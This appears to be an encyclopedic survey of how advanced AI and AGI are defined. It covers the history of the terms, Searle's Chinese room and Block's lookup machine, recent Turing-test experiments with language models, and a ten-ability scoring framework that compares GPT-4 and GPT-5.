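# Definitions of advanced AI: mind-like, human-level, general-purpose and autonomous

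## The terms and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence with broad ability, most often ability that matches or exceeds a human's. Writers also use the terms strong AI, human-level AI, transformative AI, general-purpose AI, powerful AI and superintelligence, and many use two or three of these names for the same thing. No definition of AGI is generally accepted. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun with his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The article also reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, and that Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that the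 model was AGI. Part of this disagreement is about what the word means. By some older definitions, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the field reached AGI several years ago, and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. These programs learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. An agent is a system that acts in an environment to pursue a goal. Many current agents are language models with access to tools such as a web browser. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers usually test a language model on many benchmarks and, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), treat the results as evidence for or against general intelligence.

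### Where the words came from

The goal of building advanced AI is older than most of the names for it. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted a group of scientists to spend a summer finding out how machines could use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". That is close to what many people now mean by AGI, which may be why Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to the mid-20th century, although it came decades later. John McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence", had a rival in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Cyborg Anthropology's *History of the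 Term AI* quotes McCarthy as saying that he wanted neither to accept Wiener "as a guru" nor to argue with him.

"Strong AI" was originally the name of a philosophical thesis. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), where he argued against the thesis and contrasted it with "weak" or "cautious" AI. Weak AI holds that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, while strong AI holds that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". "Strong" therefore did not describe performance, since any program, whether clumsy or brilliant, might have or lack a mind in Searle's sense. Later writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used "strong AI" to mean highly capable machines and "narrow AI" as its opposite.

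The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud was worried that new technologies would set off an arms race. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They can gain general knowledge, work with it and reason from it, and people can use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that such systems need not imitate the brain or be conscious. It mattered to him that they could replace human brains in work such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle, because an arsenal that needs no people has no one who gets tired or refuses orders. When Kahn (2026) quotes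 the definition in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, he leaves out the words "industrial or military" and the list of tasks that Gubrud had in mind.

Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and the term was later invented again. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Most of the field was then building systems for single tasks, and talking about thinking machines hurt a researcher's reputation. Goertzel told Musser that people "thought you were a nutcase". The book's working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel dropped it because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way, as he explains in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The book came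 out under that title in 2007, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, although Goertzel recalls it as 2005.

The editors had also considered "strong AI", but Goertzel gives two reasons against it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. The opposite term, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning. Goertzel paraphrases that meaning as the view that we should credit a mind to whatever behaves as if it had one. This is not quite Searle's definition, which is that running the right program is enough to have a mind. "AGI" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel also acknowledged the term's weaknesses, writing that no real system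 is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

The other names each answered some further dissatisfaction:

- "Human-level AI" has no clear inventor. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson used it in 2005 to argue for general, teachable systems in place of special-purpose ones.
- "Superintelligence" marks a contrast with the human level itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of 2014 made "superintelligence" the standard word.
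- "Transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed in 2016, shifts attention from abilities to consequences: it means AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- "General-purpose AI" entered European law with the AI Act of 2024, because a law that sorted products by their intended purpose had trouble with models that have no single one.
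- "Powerful AI" is the preference of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered too much science fiction and hype.

So the terms contrasted, in turn, with a tool that has no mind, a system that does only one thing, a machine no better than a person, a list of abilities, a product with one purpose, and the word "AGI". Most of these contrasts have disappeared in everyday use. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or are wondering whether the system is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, gives "artificial general intelligence" as another name for superintelligence and, in the next sentence, "strong AI" as another name for AGI. Merging the terms hides the difference between generality and superhuman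 ability. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but has no generality.

The term AGI never had a single original meaning. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the common argument that claims of arrival depend on redefining a term that originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and they count economic definitions among the later dilutions. Goertzel's circle did use the term for that kind of competence, but Gubrud's earlier definition already depended on whether a machine can take over human work.

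### Four questions

Anyone who defines advanced AI has to settle, explicitly or by default, what to measure, which humans to compare it with, which tasks to include, and what tools and help to allow. Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation and governance of AI at the University of Sydney, raised most of these questions in Information Age when criticizing one of OpenAI's shorter definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, smarter at what, and using what tools or memory.

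The most fundamental of these choices is what to measure. A definition can measure the process inside the machine, its performance, its capacity to learn, the actions it takes without direction, or the effect of its use on the world. These measures can give different results, even for animals. Pigeons trained to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without could also sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite this result to show that correct output does not prove the abstract understanding a person would use. The pigeons would meet a definition based on performance at that task, but might not meet one based on process. Performance and the capacity to learn can differ too. François Chollet, the researcher behind a well-known series of puzzle tests, argues that a developer can achieve high skill at almost any benchmark with enough training data, so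 a high score may reveal little about how the system would handle something new.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a taxonomy of AGI definitions, treats the choice between human-like processes and human-like outcomes as one of the main differences between definitions. Those who choose outcomes mostly do so because outcomes are easier to test. The taxonomy adds that nobody yet knows whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results. A definition that assumes either answer settles an empirical question without evidence.

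Kahn lists the humans an AI might be compared with: an average person, the people with the highest IQs, or the best expert in each field. Even careful academic proposals differ. One by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others uses a "well-educated adult", while one from Google DeepMind uses a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. People on opposite sides of the debate also tend to make opposite choices of comparison group and tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports a suggestion by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, that some models may already have reached a kind of AGI; her evidence is that the company's model Claude writes code about as well as its top engineers. Walsh expects to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. They could both be right, because Amodei is comparing AI with top experts at one kind of work, while Walsh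 is comparing it with a child at any task.

The range of tasks AGI is expected to cover has shrunk. According to Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged behind, the field narrowed this to whatever a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" part of that. Each step makes the target easier to reach without changing its name, and each involves a judgement about which activities matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that leaving out physical work ranks the mental above the physical, and that one influential framework does so without explaining why, although physical tasks seem no harder to test. Johnson similarly objects to using economic value, because what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and institutions, and leaves out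 much of care and ethical judgement. The word "general" does not settle which tasks to include either. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, among them the variety of tasks a system can already do, the ability to learn any task through training, and success on material absent from the training data.

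Tools and help get the least attention in definitions, though they can change the result a great deal. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on GPT-6, reports that scores on the same set of questions differed by up to 37 percentage points depending on the interface through which the model worked. Budget matters too. According to Science News, OpenAI's earlier model o3 made a large advance on one of Chollet's tests at about $30 a puzzle in its efficient mode and around $3,000 in a costlier one, and a definition that sets no budget treats the two as the same achievement. The result also depends on how reliable the tester requires the model to be. Huxiu puts the time that GPT-6 can work independently at 12 hours if it has to succeed half the time and at 70 minutes if it has to succeed in 80% of attempts. Neither figure is the model's "real" ability without a threshold,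 meaning the score or condition at which the term is supposed to apply. The conditions for the human comparison need the same care, since a person with a search engine and a week to spare can do more than a person in an exam hall.

The phrase "better than humans at most tasks" is ambiguous. "Better" could mean more accurate, cheaper or faster. Goertzel, for example, told Musser that Astra does only things he could do himself, but does them faster. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the working time they take. If a system beats people at 60 of the 100 tasks in a job, but those 60 fill only a fifth of the working week, it is better at most of the tasks but not at most of the work.

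"Humans" is more ambiguous still, because it doesn't specify which humans. Suppose only one adult in a hundred has ever learnt each of 1,000 specialist tasks. A system that performs every task like a passable trainee beats the median adult on all 1,000 and may beat the median practitioner on none. A definition could use any of three comparison groups (the median adult, the median practitioner, the best expert), three lists of tasks (everything people do, everything they do at a computer, everything they do at a computer for pay), two ways of counting "most" and two rules about tools. The same six words therefore allow 36 definitions, not counting different meanings of "better".

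The definitions in circulation fall into five families, according to what they measure:

- Mind-like definitions require that the machine think or understand, and in some versions that it be conscious.
- Human-level definitions require that it perform as well as some group of people on cognitive tasks, by whatever means.
- Definitions by generality require breadth, either in what the system can already do or in what it can learn.
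- Definitions by autonomy require that it pursue goals without human direction at each step.
- Definitions by effect look past the machine to the jobs it can take over or the change it brings about in society.

Many definitions belong to more than one family. The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", combines autonomy, a comparison with humans and a set of economically valuable tasks. The definition in Goertzel's book, as Kahn quotes it, requires a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. A system could meet the last two conditions but have little self-understanding. Two readers could then disagree about whether it was AGI, depending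 on how much self-understanding each thought reasonable.

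## Advanced AI as a machine with a mind

Under mind-like definitions, whether a machine counts as advanced AI depends on its internal processes as well as its output. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives an example of why this might matter. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black on one board and White on the other, and copies each grandmaster's move onto the other board. His moves are brilliant, although he need not understand chess. Anyone who judged him by his moves alone would call him a genius and wrongly expect him to play as well without a grandmaster's moves to copy.

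Good results can have very different causes, and the cause determines how a machine behaves in untested situations. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that a low benchmark score can also mislead, because the material may not have been in the machine's training data. People don't consider a competent adult unintelligent for failing an exam in a subject she has never studied. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also complain that a definition based on performance gives researchers no idea what to build.

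Someone who asks for a mind in the machine may be asking for any of these:

- Understanding: the machine grasps what its words and symbols refer to.
- Human-like thought: the machine works by processes resembling those of human thinking.
- Consciousness: the machine has experiences, such as feeling pain.

Writers often fail to distinguish between understanding, thinking as humans do, and feeling, but a being can have one without another. An intelligent alien might understand physics through processes quite unlike ours, and an animal may feel pain without being able to follow a story.

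### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle objects to strong AI, the view that the right program is enough for a mind, but not to weak AI. His argument is about understanding, and his main example is the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same answer by using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that such a program literally understood the story and also explained how people understand stories.

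Searle tested these claims by imagining that he did the program's job himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the earlier ones purely by shape.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back.
4. Without his knowing it, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers.
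5. After some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

In Searle's terms, the program supplies syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (what the symbols mean). He held that the details of Schank's programs made no difference to the argument, so it should also apply to a language model. A person with enough paper and time could do the model's arithmetic by hand and write out a Chinese answer without knowing what it meant. Searle did accept that machines can think. He regarded the brain as one that does, and allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers would too.

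According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that he now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which symbol follows which. He adds that if the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands, because at some level of description it processes information too.

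The memorising answer is weaker than it looks. Searle infers that the system cannot understand because it is part of a man who doesn't, but a part can have a property that the whole lacks, such as a heart's weight of 300 grams. His point about squiggles is better, though a defender of the systems reply would simply deny it, and Searle's evidence is that the man finds no understanding of Chinese in his own mind. Searle accuses the other side of assuming what it has to prove, and the other side can say the same of him. He can still fairly ask anyone who credits a program with understanding to explain what that understanding consists in besides the right answers.

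Two further replies add something the room lacks. The first puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols. The second has the program simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, has the man turn the valves according to the rules, and asks where the understanding is. If Searle is right, a program could reproduce the formal structure of human thought exactly and still understand nothing. A machine could therefore satisfy a definition that requires human-like thought without satisfying one that requires understanding.

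### Block's lookup machine

Block was arguing against definitions that depend only on behaviour. The best known is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Block first improved the test by removing the judge, because judges are easy to fool. A simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block instead defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

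People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, a large team picks out all those in which one speaker's contributions are always sensible, and records them on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, prints the fourth line of one of them, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only retrieves what programmers thought of beforehand, including any jokes.

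Block's argument is probably the best one against purely behavioural definitions, because it fully describes how the machine works and doesn't depend on a view about meaning or on what the man in Searle's Chinese room reports. It is also modest, since it rules out at least one kind of inner process without requiring the human kind. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and only later discover that their psychology works quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent.

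One objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block's own calculation supports it. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since the behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. That answer works against a philosopher who holds that intelligence simply is the capacity for sensible talk. The counterexample is less of a problem for an engineer who wants to test machines that exist, because if lookup cannot fit in any real computer, good conversation is evidence of something better than lookup.

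A defender could write this into the definition by requiring sensible responses without exponential growth in computation. Block welcomes the amendment because it adds a condition on the inner process, which concedes his point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to him, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

A language model cannot be Block's machine, because no computer could store the table. Block also suggested a hybrid that needs less storage, combining a limited store of conversations with a set of Weizenbaum's tricks. It might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and misreads things. How far a given model relies on stored material is an empirical question that its total test score does not answer. A model's having been designed by people does not count against its intelligence. Block accepted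 that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own.

### Human-like and human-level

Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably. Human-like intelligence means thinking the way humans do, while human-level intelligence means thinking as well as humans do. Neither implies the other. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does, so it was at least human-level at chess without being human-like. Schank's story programs may illustrate the reverse. They were meant to simulate how people understand stories, and if Schank was right about how people use their knowledge of restaurants, the programs were human-like in that respect, though they could read far less than any adult can.

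A mistake that no person would make is therefore evidence that a model is not human-like, but not necessarily that it is below human level. Similarly, a high score is evidence of human-level ability, but not necessarily of a human-like process. Researchers disagree about how much the processes differ. In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) review evidence from cognitive science and AI research and challenge the assumed divide between human and artificial cognition.

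### Can anyone learn a mind from data?

Some cognitive scientists want AI to be human-like because for them its purpose is to explain human thought. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, gave AI two goals: to get computers to do smart things so that people don't have to, and to simulate people to find out how they work. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that the engineering goal has crowded out the scientific one. They accept that we can understand cognition as a form of computation, but argue, with a mathematical proof, that engineers cannot in practice recreate it by training a system on human data.

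The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes of situations paired with what humans do in them. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable algorithm exists. She has to find an algorithm *A*, small enough for her computer's memory, such that

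Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in that situation, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it, which may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. This is a very low standard. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and a margin of one in 10,000 would raise the requirement to only 1.01%. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

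van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable, meaning roughly that the time any method needs grows so quickly with *n* that realistic cases are out of reach. They start from a puzzle that was already known to be intractable. The solver receives samples of inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, efficient program predicts the digit every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must find out which. Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the puzzle's samples, treating the inputs as situations and the digits as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, the digits would be predictable, and if repeated attempts failed, they would not be. Her method would solve a puzzle that no fast method can solve, so she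 cannot have one. The paper concludes that any AI built in the short run is at best a "decoy", far from human behaviour however impressive it looks.

Guerzhoy (2024) makes the main published objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The task is informally about human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that can learn from almost any source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is far more orderly than an arbitrary source of this kind. For example, human chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that if the proof worked, replacing "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, would prove that no system can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. The same kind of substitution would also prove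 that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

This objection seems right. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no efficient method can learn from every such source of data, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and account for the built-in leanings of real learning systems, which may suit the problem. Guerzhoy adds that nobody, himself included, has shown that human behaviour is easy to learn.

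In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) notes that intractability arguments rest on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. He also observes that physical processes on Earth did produce creatures that use language, which would have been an exponentially unlikely accident if producing them were intractable. This is a reasonable point against the idea that human-level language is physically unattainable, but evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and it is unclear how much of that an engineer could do without.

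Another difficulty is that Dr. Ingenia's task is only about behaviour. An algorithm passes if it does what a human might do, whatever goes on inside it, so even a sound proof would not be about minds in Searle's sense. The proof also would not cover every machine that outperforms people, because a machine can reach human-level performance without being human-like. A program that never makes an arithmetic mistake is better at arithmetic than any human, and for that reason may be a poor match for what humans do.

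*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the broader claim that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system an engineer would have to model to produce AGI. By contrast, van Rooij and colleagues grant that an algorithm for human cognition exists and argue only that no one can find it in a realistic time.

### Consciousness as a criterion

Consciousness comes into the debate mainly through critics of performance-based definitions. Their standard example is the philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like an intelligent person but experiences nothing. If intelligence requires experience, the zombie isn't intelligent, and no test of its behaviour can reveal this.

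Subasioglu and Subasioglu are among those critics, but they leave consciousness out of their own definition. Their criteria don't measure it or sentience, which they define as the capacity for subjective experience such as pleasure or distress. Consciousness, for them, also includes having information available for reasoning and report. They point out that the zombie objection works only if intelligence requires experience, and that some definitions avoid the question. Allen Newell, for instance, characterised intelligence by an agent's knowledge and goals. Their own "True Intelligence" depends on how a system is organised. The system needs, among other things, built-in drives, knowledge that it can reorganise as it goes, and a body whose senses feed a shared picture of the world. They leave open whether meeting all their conditions would be enough.

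Most laboratories leave consciousness, and usually all inner processes, out of their definitions of advanced AI. OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI both classify systems by what they can do. One reason is that nobody can measure consciousness directly, so a definition that required it would have no usable threshold. Another is that if a system without consciousness would write the same software and pose the same dangers as a conscious one, a company can forecast sales and risks without asking whether the system feels anything. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also suspect a commercial motive, since investors prefer measures with a clear return. But a definition that omits consciousness cannot settle whether a machine can suffer, which would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it.

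### What would count as evidence

Showing that a machine has a mind requires a theory of which inner features make something a mind and a way to find those features in a machine, in addition to the answer key and pass mark needed to score a test.

Human-like thought is the easiest of the three demands to investigate. Researchers can compare a system's mistakes with people's, see whether both find the same problems hard, and examine how the system works inside. But matching behaviour does not establish that the underlying process is the same. Van Rooij and colleagues use the example of sorting. Many different procedures put a list in the same order, so the sorted list does not show which one was used. Timings and errors narrow the possibilities, but never to just one. Such tests are therefore better at showing that a system is not human-like than at showing that it is. In *Combining Psychology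 With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest warn that AI researchers have a history of mistaking the systems they build for theories of cognition, or even for minds.

It is less clear what to look for inside a machine as evidence of understanding. Opening up Block's machine would settle the matter, because it contains only tape and a search routine. A trained neural network is harder to judge. Block held that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of information processing, but admitted that he could not say what the richness was. Searle's standard is harder still to apply. He agreed that we would naturally attribute a mind to a convincing robot, but thought we should stop doing so if we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He thought a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, but never specified which of the brain's powers those are.

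A common response to Searle is that we know other people's minds only by their behaviour, so we should judge machines the same way. Searle replied that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. This is a fair answer about the meaning of "understand", but it provides no way to test whether a machine understands.

The evidence for consciousness is weaker still. Searle says we credit apes and dogs with minds because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, noses and skin. With a computer we have only the behaviour, and even that is hard to interpret in a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings and could describe them convincingly whether or not it had any.

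## Advanced AI as a match for human cognitive performance

Definitions of human-level AI avoid most of these difficulties because they depend only on how well a machine performs. They still need a standard, and human performance is the obvious one. Researchers disagree about what general intelligence is, but nearly all accept that people have it, and there is no other uncontested example. Human performance is also easy to measure. Psychologists have tested people for more than a century, and anyone who doubts a human score can repeat the test with volunteers. The standard also seems fair, because if a machine can do whatever an intelligent person can do, it is hard to justify calling only the person intelligent.

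### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed the comparison in 1950. As *RogueAI* (2026) recounts, he thought the question "can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. In the original game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be one. Turing gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, the five minutes of questioning and the 70% figure often quoted as his pass mark come from a separate prediction about machines in the year 2000.

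Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a careful modern version of the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first reported the main result in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human whom the interrogator had to identify. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then chose the one that seemed human. They analysed 1,023 games, in which the typical conversation had eight messages.

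The instructions to the models made a large difference. In some games, a short prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as the rules and recent news. In others, the prompt also gave the model the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat the real person in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B did so in 56%. Without it, they won 36% and 38%. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations. The newer GPT-5, again with a persona, won 59% of the time, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

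A result of 73% is odd for a test meant to show that a machine is indistinguishable from a person, because interrogators who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time. These interrogators could tell them apart in a sense, since reversing all their verdicts would have made them right in 73% of the games. They were wrong about which was human because GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than actual people did. Real people often do not fit that idea, and in an earlier experiment that *Who are you?* cites, human participants passed as human only 66% of the time.

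The interrogators' methods help to explain this. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something, so a model can fail by showing far more knowledge than most people have. Ben Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The test can also overrate a weak machine. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, while GPT-4o, a far more capable model, won 21% playing without a persona.

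Bergen also suggested that the models are better at appearing human than at working out how to do it, because they needed a persona written by researchers. An experiment in Finland casts doubt on this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same instructions as human players and had it write its own prompt. They expected Finnish judges to identify the model, since models have relatively little Finnish training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on style, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model.

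Segersven and Henttonen treat the Turing test as a measure of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular community, so a machine might pass in one community and fail in another. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. They also think that people who dismiss a pass as mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. This is a fair point, since the interrogator can ask anything and follow up on any weak answer. But fluent, fitting text is no longer a rare sign of thought, and *RogueAI* argues that the test relied on that rarity. Few researchers now take a pass as good evidence of intelligence.

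### Ten abilities and one score

Another way to compare machines with people is to test many abilities separately, as psychologists do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and deep as those of a "well-educated adult". The comparison is with one such adult, not the combined skills of all of them. The definition leaves out physical skills, and the paper does not offer it as a measure of how much paid work a machine could take over.

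They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists gave many different tests to large numbers of people and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The resulting hierarchy has dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, such as remembering a story, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and the general factor *g* at the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* remarks that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting this literature, although it defines the term.

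Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and divide the points among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In one question about beliefs, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. In the adaptation task, the system must discover a hidden sorting rule when told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning, losing the adaptation point and 2 of the 4 points for induction.

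| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
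| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

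This is a jagged profile, meaning very high ability in some areas and very low ability in others. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. To test this kind of memory, the testers would, for instance, ask it to summarise the end of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. A healthy adult who gets full marks in calculus could do this easily.

A system counts as AGI at 100%, which is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, and that a college degree is not enough. A graduate who can't keep a beat would lose a point, and a deaf graduate would lose most of the points for auditory processing. Many people whose general intelligence nobody doubts would therefore score below 100%.

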